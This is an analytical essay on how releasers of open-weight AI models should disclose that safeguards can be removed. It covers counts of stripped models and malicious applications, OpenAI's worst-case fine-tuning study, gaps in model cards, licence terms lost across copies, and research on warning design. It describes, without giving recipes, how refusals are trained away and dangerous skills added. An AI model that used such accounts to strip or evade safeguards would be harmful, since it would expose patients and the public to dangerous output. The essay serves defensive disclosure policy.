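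10a Labs also found 1,643 GitHub applications that use stripped models (models with their safeguards removed), and a quarter of these applications were explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up months before the new tool appeared, when software for downloading and running models was becoming much easier to use. This suggests that convenience contributed more to the growth than the supply of stripped models did, and far more than anything in a releaser's documentation.

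The companies' responses have been limited. Google told the Financial Times that this kind of removal is "a known technical challenge facing all open models", but the model card for Gemma 4 leaves this out. GitHub said that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code with educational value, even if someone could use it to develop malware. Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said that Meta doesn't release models that it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. If a model's refusals can be removed in ten minutes, only mitigations that still work after the removal should count toward that judgment.

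Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* as not suitable for all audiences. Deleting models has also had little effect. One large redistributor's account has disappeared from the platform, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models are still circulating.

Alice did not notify Meta, Google or GitHub before it shared its findings with the newspaper. Researchers who find a software flaw normally warn the vendor first, so that a fix is ready when the news comes out. Here Meta and Google had no fix to prepare, but advance notice could have given GitHub time to decide what to do about the tool.

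### OpenAI's reasons for publishing its method

In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues discuss responsible disclosure in three sentences. They acknowledge that their description could inform adversaries, but say that they share only high-level details and that this concern doesn't outweigh the benefits of being transparent about the process. They also withhold the weights of the modified models.

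The decision looks right, but the argument for it doesn't distinguish removing refusals from adding dangerous skills. Wallace and colleagues cite several earlier papers on removing refusals and several versions of other companies' models with refusals removed, so an attacker learned almost nothing from the news that OpenAI had also done it. Training a model to be better at dangerous tasks is much less common, and no tool does it in ten minutes.

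The description of that training is also a little more specific than "high-level" suggests. Wallace and colleagues name the public datasets they used and explain in a sentence how they made training material for the model's weakest skill. They also report which techniques helped, so a skilled team could save time by skipping those that didn't.

However, the description omits much, including the training settings, the company's internal datasets and the tasks themselves. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The description therefore contains nothing a novice could use, though it gives an expert team a modest head start.

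They are vaguer about the benefits of transparency. One benefit they hope for is that other developers will use the method as guidance, but the early signs were poor. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues want shared release standards because otherwise the public can only take each developer's word that a model is safe. An outline of OpenAI's test is enough to show another company what kind of test to run, but an outsider would need more detail to repeat it and check the result.

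OpenAI partly solved this by sharing more detail with METR in confidence. Reviewers who see the recipe can criticise it without putting it online. The arrangement works less well when the company controls what reviewers may publish about their conclusions.

### Two remaining objections

Even if attackers learn nothing new, an official statement could make removal seem acceptable. A model card that lists the price of removing refusals next to the memory requirements might read like a description of a feature. Some companies already treat removal as a feature. 10a Labs describes a commercial AI service that paid for a version of a Mistral model with its safeguards removed, which other people then copied 73 times on Hugging Face.

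There is little sign that saying less prevents safeguard removal. Google's terms for the early Gemma models prohibited people from circumventing safety filters, yet Gemma accounts for 17% of the stripped models of Western origin that 10a Labs could trace to a base model. The Gemma 4 card doesn't mention removal, but the model still lost its safeguards within 90 minutes. OpenAI did warn about removal, and Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss. These cases can't isolate the effect of a warning, because popular models attract more removal attempts regardless. A releaser can reduce the risk of seeming to approve of removal by describing it alongside the model's other risks and then explaining what the deployer should do about it.

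The other objection is that disclosure saves novices time. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing safety features once took a more informed and persistent person, but is now much easier for the average person. A novice who takes a refusal as final might learn from a model card that it isn't, and start searching for a way around it.

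This harm is real but probably small. Someone who gives up after one refusal is usually typing into an app and is unlikely to read the documentation of the model behind it. Someone curious enough to read a model card can find copies with the safeguards removed through an ordinary search. The objection is much stronger against naming a particular tool or linking to such a copy, because that would save the reader the search. No deployer needs either, so a releaser loses nothing by leaving them out. Similarly, it is useful for a card to tell deployers that the releaser did not test merging with other models, but a list of specific untried attacks would mostly show attackers where to begin.

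### A rule for each level

| What the releaser could publish | Rule | Evidence that would change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that safeguards can be removed | Always publish it in the model card, including accidental loss through harmless fine-tuning | Repeated outside tests in which a safeguard holds against well-funded attackers; the card should then report those results instead |
| The cost of removal | Publish it with the date, the budget and the result of harmless fine-tuning | Signs that attackers choose models by published cost, such as a jump in stripped copies soon after a card gives a low figure |
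| The type of method | Publish it if the research literature already describes it; if it is new, tell outside reviewers and other releasers first | A new method turning up in public tools, which removes the reason to wait |
| A recipe for removing refusals | Keep it out of the documentation and share it privately with people who check the results | Independent researchers being unable to test a safety claim because no releaser will give them access |
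| A recipe for adding dangerous capability | Do not publish it; report the assumed attacker, the scores and the conclusion | Specialists outside the company finding that the data and method are already public and give no real help |

The rule for new methods lets researchers delay publication because other developers can still change models they haven't released. The delay is the nearest equivalent to the time a software vendor gets to prepare a fix. For example, if a laboratory finds an easy way around data filtering, a company about to publish a filtered model can test for it and postpone the release. The delay should be short because it doesn't help models that are already released, whose deployers are relying on a safeguard that no longer works as described.

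The strictest rule applies to the recipe for adding capability, because the evidence about refusals doesn't carry over to it. Thousands of models with their refusals removed are available, so one more set of instructions for removing refusals changes little. Specialist data for dangerous work is much scarcer, and a releaser that publishes it may give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Even describing the type of method calls for more caution. "We trained the model on specialist biology material" is enough detail for a model card.

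A releaser may still find its own figure for the cost of removing safeguards too alarming to publish, for example because $20 of fine-tuning makes a model with unusual knowledge of pathogens answer anything. Leaving the figure out would not protect anyone for long, since anyone who downloads the model can spend $20 and find out. A releaser in that position has a reason to withhold the weights.

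## Checking whether the disclosure exists and stays with copies

A clinic can act on a warning about removable safeguards only if the releaser wrote one and the clinic's download page still shows it. Researchers have counted how often releasers write about tampering and have tracked licence terms through hundreds of thousands of copied models. They found poor disclosure and poor retention of licence terms, though nobody has yet measured exactly what a deployer would want to know.

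### What ten releasers reported

Casper and colleagues ranked organisations by their total downloads on Hugging Face on 15 October 2025. They kept the top ten that had released a general-purpose model that year and read the documentation for each one's most downloaded model. They recorded how much each organisation had written about five subjects: choosing training data for safety, training the model to resist tampering, testing it under tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing copies.

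| Model family | Choosing training data for safety | Tests under tampering |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Granite 3.3 (IBM) | A dedicated section | No mention |
| Nemotron Nano (NVIDIA) | A paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | A paragraph | No mention |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | One to three sentences | No mention |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | One to three sentences | No mention |
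| DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 (Z.AI), EXAONE Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten mentioned the other three subjects. In a second group, which consisted of image and video generators that people often use for deepfakes, only the documentation for FLUX and Wan mentioned choosing data for safety.

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" doesn't mean a releaser did nothing, and they didn't judge the quality of what releasers wrote. How much we can infer from silence probably depends on the subject. A company that had trained its model to resist tampering would have every reason to advertise it, so silence suggests it hadn't. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open models of seven companies, five of them in this sample, but this is weak confirmation because it relied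 largely on the same public pages. Silence about tampering tests is less informative, because a company could run them, dislike the results and not publish them.

The count in the training data column is too high because some of the passages describe safety training late in development, which further training can undo, rather than the filtering of text before pretraining. But the count leaves out the separate filters that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released, which would be more useful to a clinic than a paragraph about data.

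The sample also predates every model released in 2026, and some practices have changed since. Z.AI's documentation for GLM-4.5 covered none of the five subjects. The company staged the release of GLM-5.3, but that model's card includes no test with the safeguards removed. Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling with its refusals suppressed and published its conclusions without scores. DeepSeek has promised in a new policy to test without server-side filters, which is a much milder check than fine-tuning. Google's card for Gemma 4 still doesn't mention safeguard removal. These cases show changes at a few companies but don't establish a general shift, because a proper repeat of the count would also need the 2026 reports for Qwen, Kimi and Nemotron.

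### What keyword counts can show

Chae and colleagues covered far more models in much less depth. They took the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and checked what each one's documentation contained:

- 498 had a model card (99.6%).
- 425 stated a licence (85.0%).
- 376 had safety-specific content (75.2%).
- 106 referred to an acceptable use policy (21.2%).

The third figure needs care because Chae and colleagues searched for safety content by keyword. Their word lists, based on NIST's risk profile for generative AI, include some words that are very common in model cards. "Capabilities" counts towards both weapons information and information security, "synthetic" towards abusive content, and "environment" towards environmental harm. A sentence stating that the developer used synthetic data to improve the model's coding capabilities in a terminal environment would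 therefore register in four risk categories, even though it has nothing to do with safety.

So although 256 cards matched the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, not all of them necessarily discuss weapons. A keyword search also can't distinguish "may generate harmful content" from a test result, and it can miss safety text in a linked report. The 75.2% is best read as a generous estimate of the share of pages that mention safety at all. The share that disclose removable safeguards must be smaller, and a keyword search can't measure it. At five minutes a card, one person could check all 500 for that disclosure in about a week.

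Keyword counts are better for comparing developers, since the same flawed list applies to all of them. Cards from Meta and Google contain many more of the keywords than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the counts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, also finds that safety practices differ widely between developers and that there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release advanced models openly.

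Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards that found the cards notably weak in describing limitations and evaluation, the parts a deployer needs most.

### What copying loses

Hugging Face (2026) reports that it hosted more than two million public models in 2025 and that its users increasingly make derivatives. A fine-tuned model keeps most of the original's capabilities. The documentation doesn't carry over in the same way, because whoever uploads the new model writes a new page and decides what to include.

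Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured the loss for one kind of text, licence terms that prohibit harmful uses such as surveillance or malware. From a snapshot of 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories, they extracted about a million links between a model and its derivative. They then took 1,916 original models whose licences restricted use and followed their 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps:

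> share remaining after h steps ≈ 0.5^(h ÷ 1.31)

By this formula, about 59% of first-generation derivatives keep the restriction, as do 35% of the second generation and 20% of the third. The formula was fitted to all generations together, so the true figure for any one generation will differ somewhat.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether a reader could work out from public pages which terms apply to a copy. A copy that openly drops a restriction passes this test, since the reader can see the conflict, but only 38% of models one step from the original passed. The share rose above half at times between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 9% at the seventh, which Xu and colleagues emphasise and call the governance horizon. The first step matters more to most deployers, because derivatives are most numerous within a few steps of an original and more than half of direct copies already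 fail.

These results are about licences, not warnings that someone can train away a model's refusals. A licence has its own field on a Hugging Face page, and redistributors often have a legal duty to pass it on. A safety warning usually has neither advantage, which suggests it survives less often. But some uploaders copy the whole model card, as Unsloth did for Muse Glimmer, so the warning survives even if it no longer describes the copy. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million Hugging Face models, found that model cards get shorter from one generation to the next and that phrases such as "automatically generated" become much more common. An automatically generated card is unlikely to report that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals.

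This seems to come more from carelessness than from evasion. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines the licences of 908,449 models. Of the adapters, which are small files of changes that people load on top of the original model, 56.67% had no licence. Among fine-tuned models, only 8.05% had a licence that differed from the original's. The two figures cover different kinds of derivative, but people evidently leave the licence field blank far more often than they change it.

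Licence terms are also lost when developers build a model into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that licences written specifically for machine learning, many of which prohibit certain uses, were kept in only 4.2% of such steps. Some of these cases may be less serious than they sound, since an application's own code can have a different licence from the model it loads. Still, someone who reads only the application's licence won't learn that the model inside it has restrictions, let alone removable safeguards.

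### Inkling's warning on other pages

The Inkling model card has a specific warning about role-play and indirect requests, but a clinic that finds the model through a hosting company or a mirror (an unofficial copy of the files) might never open that card. For example, NVIDIA (2026) offers Inkling through its own catalogue, with its own summary of the safety information, and a Hugging Face user called xlr8harder published *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*.

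| In the original card | On NVIDIA's page | On the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes complies with role-play and indirect requests | Missing | Missing |
| 78.0% on adversarial FORTRESS requests, 98.6% on StrongREJECT | Only the 98.6% | Missing |
| Tests with refusals suppressed, and the conclusion | The tests, without the conclusion | Missing |
| Add a filter such as Llama Guard | Add "input/output moderation"; no filter named | Missing |
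| Avoid medical use without further training, validation and oversight | Human oversight in "high-stakes or safety-critical contexts" | Missing |

NVIDIA's summary isn't false, and it links to the original card, but it omits almost everything specific to Inkling. The only safety score it includes is from StrongREJECT, where Inkling and its competitors are almost level, and it leaves out the adversarial FORTRESS score that separates them. A clinic's developer who read only this page would see a score of 98.6%, a list of the dangers Thinking Machines Lab tested for and some general advice. The summary also reduces the warning about medical use, the part most relevant to the clinic, to a phrase that might not seem to cover a chatbot for booking appointments.

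Copies don't always shorten the model card. For example, Dell's portal for Hugging Face models displays the card for *Inkling-NVFP4*, the compressed version of Thinking Machines Lab's model, including the lab's own account of its safety tests.

The mirror's operator takes a third approach, omitting the safety text and linking to the original card "at the pinned revision", the exact version the operator copied. This keeps the card matched to the weights, but readers who follow the link won't see later corrections, and will find nothing if the original repository disappears. Only 25 people or programs had downloaded the mirror in the month before, so it has probably misled hardly anyone. But mirrors matter most when a releaser withdraws a model, perhaps because of a safety fault, and the link is most likely to stop working then.

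### Why use policies often don't bind

The mirror's operator also declined to pass on the rules for using Inkling. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), anyone who downloads or uses the weights, original or modified, agrees to be bound by the policy. But the company released the same weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In *Apache-2.0 license clarification*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, a user pointed out that the policy covers the weights as well as access through the company's servers. The mirror's operator concluded that the policy is not part of the Apache licence and is not a condition of using the copy. NVIDIA doesn't mention the policy and adds its own agreement.

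Chae and colleagues explain why the operator has a good case. Apache 2.0 is a one-sided grant that gives everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the model, and it takes effect without their acceptance. Its full list of conditions for redistribution doesn't include obeying a separate policy. A use policy works more like a contract, so it needs the user's agreement or something a court will treat as equivalent. American courts have generally doubted that a link to terms is enough when the user had no real notice of them, though rulings vary by jurisdiction.

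The licences rest mainly on copyright, which requires a human author, and it is unsettled whether model weights qualify for copyright protection. Even a releaser with a sound legal case would seldom find out about a breach.

Of the 500 popular models, 61.4% had permissive licences, and only 17.8% had a custom licence with use restrictions. Alibaba publishes a separate usage policy for its Qwen models, but their model cards don't refer to it.

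Writing the policy into the licence gives it a stronger basis. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on Meta's models, anyone who redistributes Llama 4 must include the licence agreement, keep an attribution notice and display "Built with Llama". Anyone who distributes a model made from it must put "Llama" at the start of its name. These requirements help people trace a copy to its source, but they don't ensure that the copy keeps the licence terms. Xu and colleagues found substantial losses of terms in the Llama family too.

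*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of Swiss models, describes another arrangement. The weights are under Apache 2.0, but people who download them from Hugging Face must first accept the use policy, and the site records that they did. This supplies the missing agreement for those people, but anyone who gets the model from a mirror never sees the acceptance form. For a clinic, the form may be more useful as a notice than as a contract, because a releaser could put the warning about removable safeguards on it, where the clinic's developer would have to click past it to get the files.

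Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models. Their version attaches the use policy, lets the releaser end the licence of anyone who seriously breaks it, and requires people who modify a model to state in its card that they changed it. As drafted, though, people who distribute derivatives have to keep only the attribution notices from the original card, so they could credit the releaser and delete the safety warning. Adding the words "and safety warnings" to that clause would require them to keep both.

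### Keeping the warning with the model

The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose ends with a notice to people who make derivatives. The safety results apply only to the release the card covers, according to the notice, and a modified model needs new tests. Its maker may refer to the original card but shouldn't copy it word for word. The card also has fields for a version, dates, the next review and a contact. These fields are easy to fill in, but they work only if releasers, modifiers and hosts each do a small part.

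The releaser should put the version and date beside the warning and name the exact files it tested, which Inkling's card doesn't do. The warning should also be short enough for a host to reproduce in full. NVIDIA had to condense several paragraphs, but two sentences marked "keep this text with every copy" would have fit on its page unchanged.

Whoever changes the weights should rerun the refusal test and publish the new score next to the old one. If they can't run the test, writing "not retested" is useful, and much better than leaving the original score in place. Adding that note is free, so a hobbyist can do it as easily as a company.

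Each copy of a model should give two contacts for reporting faults, one for the copy and one for the original. Reports from deployers are among the few ways a releaser learns about a fault, but the safety section of Inkling's card gives no address for them. NVIDIA's page gives an NVIDIA contact, but faults in the original weights need to be reported to Thinking Machines Lab.

Many uploaders to Hugging Face already record which model theirs came from in a machine-readable field. The platform could use this field to show the original warning on every derivative's page, whatever the uploader wrote. Evidence from software packages offers some encouragement. In a comparison with PyPI, the main library of Python packages, Xu and colleagues found that licence terms also weakened over the first two steps but then roughly held, which they attribute to machine-readable links between packages.

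However, inheritance alone would leave many gaps. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which a model with no licence information takes on its ancestors' terms. The seven-step horizon did not move until the platform applied the rule to more than half of such models, because many of them have no ancestor with terms to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare something, with the strictest answer as the default, worked better. The horizon moved to 8.5 steps on average with half of the models covered, and to 19.8 with three quarters. The gains at low coverage are small, and these are simulations of licence data, but the same design would suit safeguards. Hugging Face could ask each uploader whether the copy still refuses harmful requests, and display "not tested" if they leave the answer blank.

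None of this stops someone who strips a model's safeguards and wants to hide it. It is meant for the much larger number of people who change a model for ordinary reasons and don't think about its card. If the clinic's refusal score had fallen from 78% to 60% after training on appointment letters, its notice could read:

> This is a modified copy, version 2, dated 3 November 2026. We used our appointment letters to fine-tune the model released on 15 July 2026. The safety results on the original card do not apply to this copy. On the same refusal test, the original scored 78% and this copy scored 60%. The original releaser warns that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Reports of problems with this copy go to the clinic, and reports of problems with the original model go to its releaser.

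Even if the clinic never publishes its copy, it should keep the notice with the files. Otherwise, the next developer it hires will find only the weights and the original card, which lists 78%.

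## Writing warnings that deployers act on

Deployers may not act on a warning, even if it is accurate and stays attached to every copy of a model. Researchers have tested whether people follow warnings on household chemicals and whether doctors follow warnings about the drugs they prescribe. That evidence can guide the wording of a model card, with allowance for the differences between these products and AI models.

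### How much warnings change behaviour

Product warnings usually make people behave somewhat more safely. *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997) combined 15 studies that compared people who saw a warning with people who didn't. According to *Evidence on the effects of mandatory disclaimers in advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012), the 79 comparisons in those studies showed an average gain in compliance of 15.7%, but in a third of the comparisons the warning had no effect or made people less safe.

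It is unclear whether the 15.7% is a gain in percentage points or a relative gain. If 20 in 100 clinics would install a filter without any warning, a gain of 15.7 percentage points would raise that to about 36, while a relative gain of 15.7% would raise it to about 23.

A later meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), combined 243 results from 66 articles and expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means that the label made no difference. Labels meant to get people to cut down on something or stop had a correlation of 0.18 with behaviour, and labels about using a product safely had a correlation of 0.39. As a rough guide, if half of the people in a study see a label and half of all participants comply, a correlation of 0.39 means that about 70% of those who see the label comply, compared with 30% of the others. At 0.18, the figures are 59% and 41%.

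This is encouraging for releasers, because a warning about removable safeguards is about safe use. A clinic can keep its chatbot and add a filter. But the consumer results may be too optimistic here, because developers have less to fear personally. A consumer who ignores the label on drain cleaner mostly risks their own eyes, whereas a clinic's developer who ignores a model card puts patients at risk.

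Argo and Main (2004) used more than 44 studies to look for the conditions under which warnings work better. *Warnings and Disclosures* (Andrews, 2011), a chapter in a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guide, summarises their results. People paid more attention to vivid warnings, to warnings on the product itself and to warnings on products they didn't know well. None of the conditions in the analysis affected how well people understood a warning. Andrews also reports that, contrary to what most people would expect, compliance rose when complying was more burdensome, but this finding doesn't justify making a filter harder to install.

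### What doctors do with warnings

Doctors are a closer comparison than shoppers. Like deployers, they choose a product professionally, and someone else suffers if they choose badly.

In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning, its strongest kind, about possible psychiatric side effects of the asthma drug montelukast. In *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026) followed the insurance records of more than half a million asthma patients a month. The rate at which patients started the drug fell immediately by nearly 30% and stayed down, but two years later the share of patients taking it had fallen by only about 5%. The warning coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have distorted the figures, although use of comparable asthma drugs kept rising.

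*End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, a study of anaemia drugs, also describes public health advisories in general as affecting new use but not existing use. A warning about a model will therefore do the most good on the day of release, while developers are still choosing which model to use. Mistral added its notice about missing moderation after people had already downloaded the model, and this evidence suggests that many of them would have carried on as before even if they had seen the notice.

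A warning's content and delivery also matter. In *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, Guthrie, Clark and colleagues (2013) used records from 87 Scottish general practices to compare two British warnings about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia. In 2004 the regulator sent every prescriber a letter marked urgent. It told them not to use two named drugs for the behavioural symptoms of dementia and to review patients already taking drugs of that type. The share of dementia patients on any antipsychotic immediately dropped by 5.9 percentage points, and its steady rise levelled off.

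In 2009 the regulator extended the warning to all antipsychotics, but mainly through a bulletin with limited circulation, and it asked for little more than caution in starting treatment. Prescribing didn't drop immediately, but it fell from 18.4% to 13.5% over the next two years. Other guidance on the subject, published around the same time, may have contributed to the decline.

After the 2004 letter, doctors partly replaced the two named drugs with others, at first mostly haloperidol. Similarly, a clinic that reads a frank warning on one model card might switch to a rival model whose refusals are just as easy to remove but whose card omits the warning. A releaser can reduce this risk by stating that the problem affects open-weight models in general before giving figures for its own model.

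Guthrie and colleagues also cite a systematic review of FDA warnings, which found that advice to monitor patients more closely had little effect. Advice to avoid a drug in a particular group of patients often did reduce its use, especially when the warning specified what prescribers should do. Most model cards rely on the weaker kind of advice, which asks for monitoring. For example, Thinking Machines Lab tells deployers to evaluate Inkling for their own use, and Meta recommends building dedicated test sets.

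A warning's effect is easy to overestimate. Sankar, Swanson and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Fluoroquinolone Prescribing Rates With Black Box Warnings*, examined 2.7 million visits by American patients with common infections for which the FDA had advised doctors to limit a class of antibiotics. Prescribing fell by 0.77 percentage points after the 2016 warnings, but it had been falling since before the first warning in 2013, and the estimated level rose after the 2013 warning. Anyone simply comparing prescribing before and after would have credited the warnings with a decline that was already happening. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* makes the general point that studies with stronger designs tend to find smaller or mixed effects.

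### Where a warning fails

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes how people process a warning in stages. Roughly, the reader has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it and act on it. Most model cards could fail at any of these stages.

Paul Frantz, an engineer at the University of Michigan, asked 80 students to unclog a sink with drain cleaner and apply sealant to a plant stand. He told them he was studying the effects of background music, and filmed them with a hidden camera. Pobojewski's *Product warning labels* reports that 48% read the safety information when it was in its own section of the label, and 82% read it when Frantz moved it into the directions for use. The students had scanned the label for whatever would help them finish the task and skipped the rest.

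A developer building a chatbot probably reads a model card in the same way, going to the installation command and the sample code. Safety information usually has its own section further down, the arrangement that did worse in Frantz's experiment.

Familiarity makes this worse. Wogalter and colleagues report that the more often people encounter a warning, the less likely they are to notice it. A developer who has seen "may generate harmful content" on ten model cards will hardly read it on the eleventh. In one experiment, rotating several warnings on alcohol labels taught people more than repeating a single one. Releasers don't need to rotate warnings if they include the model's own test results, which will differ from those on other cards.

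Frantz compared vague and explicit instructions on a product label. More than twice as many students took the precautions when the label used wording like "open a window" instead of "use in a well-ventilated area". When the explicit wording was also in the directions for use, compliance was six times as high as with the label as sold. The Muse Glimmer card's advice to add guardrails "as required or appropriate" is vague in the same way as "use in a well-ventilated area".

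Explicit wording takes up space, but Andrews reports that people understand disclosures of ten words or fewer better than longer ones. He advises against lengthening a disclosure to make it more specific. A releaser can be both explicit and brief by starting with one short, self-contained sentence and putting the details after it.

A mild disclaimer may give deployers a better opinion of a model than no disclaimer would. Green and Armstrong cite four experiments with 555 people in which weak negative information strengthened an already favourable view of a product. This happens when people give the message little thought, which is how most people treat a standard disclaimer. A developer who reads that a model "may occasionally produce inaccurate or objectionable output" could well conclude that the releaser looked hard and found nothing worse.

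Readers also have to believe that the recommended action works and that they can carry it out. Andrews writes that designers of warnings often neglect these beliefs, although they can strongly influence whether people protect themselves. Releasers neglect them too. Several recommend a filter without reporting in the same place how many dangerous answers it would have stopped.

A warning can backfire if it mentions how many people misbehave. Green and Armstrong describe a sign in an American national park that was meant to deter visitors from taking petrified wood but also made stealing it look common. The theft rate was 7.92% with the sign and just under 3% without it. A warning to deployers shouldn't mention that people have stripped the safeguards from thousands of models, even if that is true.

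People can accept a risk estimate without acting on it. *Cardiovascular disease risk communication and prevention*, a review of 62 trials, found that telling patients their risk of heart disease made their own estimates much more accurate. But in the seven studies that tracked prescribing, doctors did not prescribe significantly more preventive medicine. The odds of a prescription were 1.16 times those in the control groups (margin of error 0.80 to 1.69), so a moderate increase is possible but unproven.

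Warnings may work better when they come with a required action. In 2007 the FDA warned about the risks of certain anaemia drugs. According to *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients*, cancer doctors had to discuss the risks with each patient and complete a signed form, and use of the drugs in cancer care fell sharply. Dialysis providers had no such requirement and did not see the same drop. Cancer and dialysis patients differ in many other ways, so the form can't explain the whole difference. The study draws on a model of how doctors change their habits, in which information works best when combined with practical help and reminders. A model card supplies only information. A filter that is ready to install would be practical help, and a prompt to retest after each training run would be a reminder.

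### The argument that mandated disclosure fails

The American legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known case against relying on disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). As Chae and colleagues summarise it, compulsory notices such as nutrition labels and privacy policies often fail to inform or help the people they are for. The notices also take companies effort to produce, crowd out more useful information, can hurt competition, and widen inequality because educated readers benefit more than others.

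Green and Armstrong reached a similar conclusion about disclaimers that governments require in advertisements. In all 18 relevant experiments they found, the disclaimers increased confusion, and in the 15 that examined attitudes or decisions, they were ineffective or harmful. In their own experiment, for a court case about a Florida rule, 317 people saw advertisements from two dentists, one of whom had credentials in implant dentistry. People who also saw the required disclaimer were more likely to recommend the dentist without the credentials. Green and Armstrong oppose such rules on principle, but they think warnings that sellers give voluntarily are usually helpful.

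Their distinction matters because most warnings on open-weight models are voluntary. Chae and colleagues explain that EU law exempts many openly licensed models from its documentation duties, and that California's law applies only to large developers of models trained with more computing power than most open-weight models.

But two of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections also apply to voluntary notices. Every paragraph a releaser adds makes the important one harder to find, as with OpenAI's warning about system messages. Some readers are also less able to use a notice, since a clinic doesn't have the staff a bank has to interpret a table of tampering results.

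Chae and colleagues reply that these criticisms mostly concern notices for individual consumers. They argue that readers of model cards are more sophisticated and technically capable, so disclosure is less likely to burden them or fail.

The evidence on doctors weakens this reply. Doctors are highly trained and have legal and professional reasons to pay attention to warnings, but their response ranges from large to nil. *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* refers to high levels of non-adherence among prescribers. The comparison isn't exact, since taking a patient off a drug that works is harder than adding a filter. But the evidence shows that expertise alone doesn't make people follow a warning.

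Technical skill mainly helps developers understand a warning. It doesn't make them notice it, and experienced developers are probably the most likely to skip a familiar paragraph because they have seen the most model cards. Programming skill also doesn't guarantee knowledge of AI safety. A very good web developer may not know that training a model on appointment letters can weaken its refusals.

Not all deployers are skilled, either, since people can now run some models on a home computer with easy-to-use software, and customers of a hosting company may never see the model card. This evidence is indirect and doesn't establish what share of deployers could interpret a refusal score. Chae and colleagues don't give a figure either, though their reply depends on one.

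They take the criticism seriously enough to recommend against overloading model cards, but their safety card template has nine numbered sections and dozens of boxes to tick. Two of the boxes cover whether fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards and whether a little more training can degrade them, and an empty space follows for recommendations to downstream users. A releaser could tick both boxes and leave that space blank, and a clinic deploying the model would then know the hazard but not what to do about it.

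### What researchers know about model cards

The direct evidence on model cards, such as the experiment that linked more detailed cards to more downloads, is about attention and popularity rather than safe use. A developer can download a model because its card looks thorough, ignore the part about filters and let patients use the model. A good warning might even reduce downloads, if some developers conclude that they can't manage the model safely, so a releaser that judged its warnings by downloads could drop one that worked.

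To judge a warning about removable safeguards, a researcher would have to observe whether deployers who read it installed a filter, retested the model after fine-tuning or chose a different model. None of the model card studies described here did that, and Chae and colleagues list controlled experiments on downstream developers as future work. Research on product and drug warnings is the best available guide for now, and releasers should treat conclusions drawn from it as reasonable guesses.

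### Rewriting a vague sentence

The disclaimer that a model "may generate harmful content" only names a vague hazard. Wogalter and colleagues recommend four parts for a warning: a signal word such as "warning", the hazard, its consequences, and instructions for avoiding it. A model card should also give the evidence for the warning, since readers can check it.

The version below is for the hypothetical model from the sample entry on tampering, and all its figures are invented.

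> **WARNING: Ordinary fine-tuning can make this model answer dangerous requests.** This can happen with any open-weight model. In our test, this one answered 5 of 100 dangerous requests as released, and 14 after we fine-tuned it on harmless text. If your copy runs a chatbot, a distressed person who asks how to hurt themselves could get instructions. Before the public uses your copy, add our filter with the line of code below. In our test, it cut the 14 answers to 2. Then run the refusal test, which takes ten minutes. If your copy answers more than 2 requests with the filter on, do not release it to the public.

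The table lists the reason for each change and how well the evidence fits a model card.

| Change | Finding behind it | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with "WARNING" | Wogalter and colleagues: a signal word makes a warning more effective | Fairly well, until every card has one |
| Opens with a sentence of nine words | Andrews: people understand disclosures of ten words or fewer better | Partly; much of this research was on advertisements |
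| Gives test results | Wogalter and colleagues: injury statistics help people remember a warning | Partly; a refusal score is more abstract than an injury |
| Describes a person who could come to harm | Wogalter and colleagues: explicit consequences make a hazard seem more serious | Well, though the reader isn't the one at risk |
| Names the filter and a limit for release | Frantz: explicit instructions more than doubled compliance. Guthrie and colleagues: doctors respond best to specific actions | Well |
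| Reports what the filter achieves | Andrews: people need to believe that the action works | Well |
| Goes directly above the fine-tuning code | Frantz: 82% read safety information in the directions, compared with 48% elsewhere | Well, if developers read cards as students read labels |

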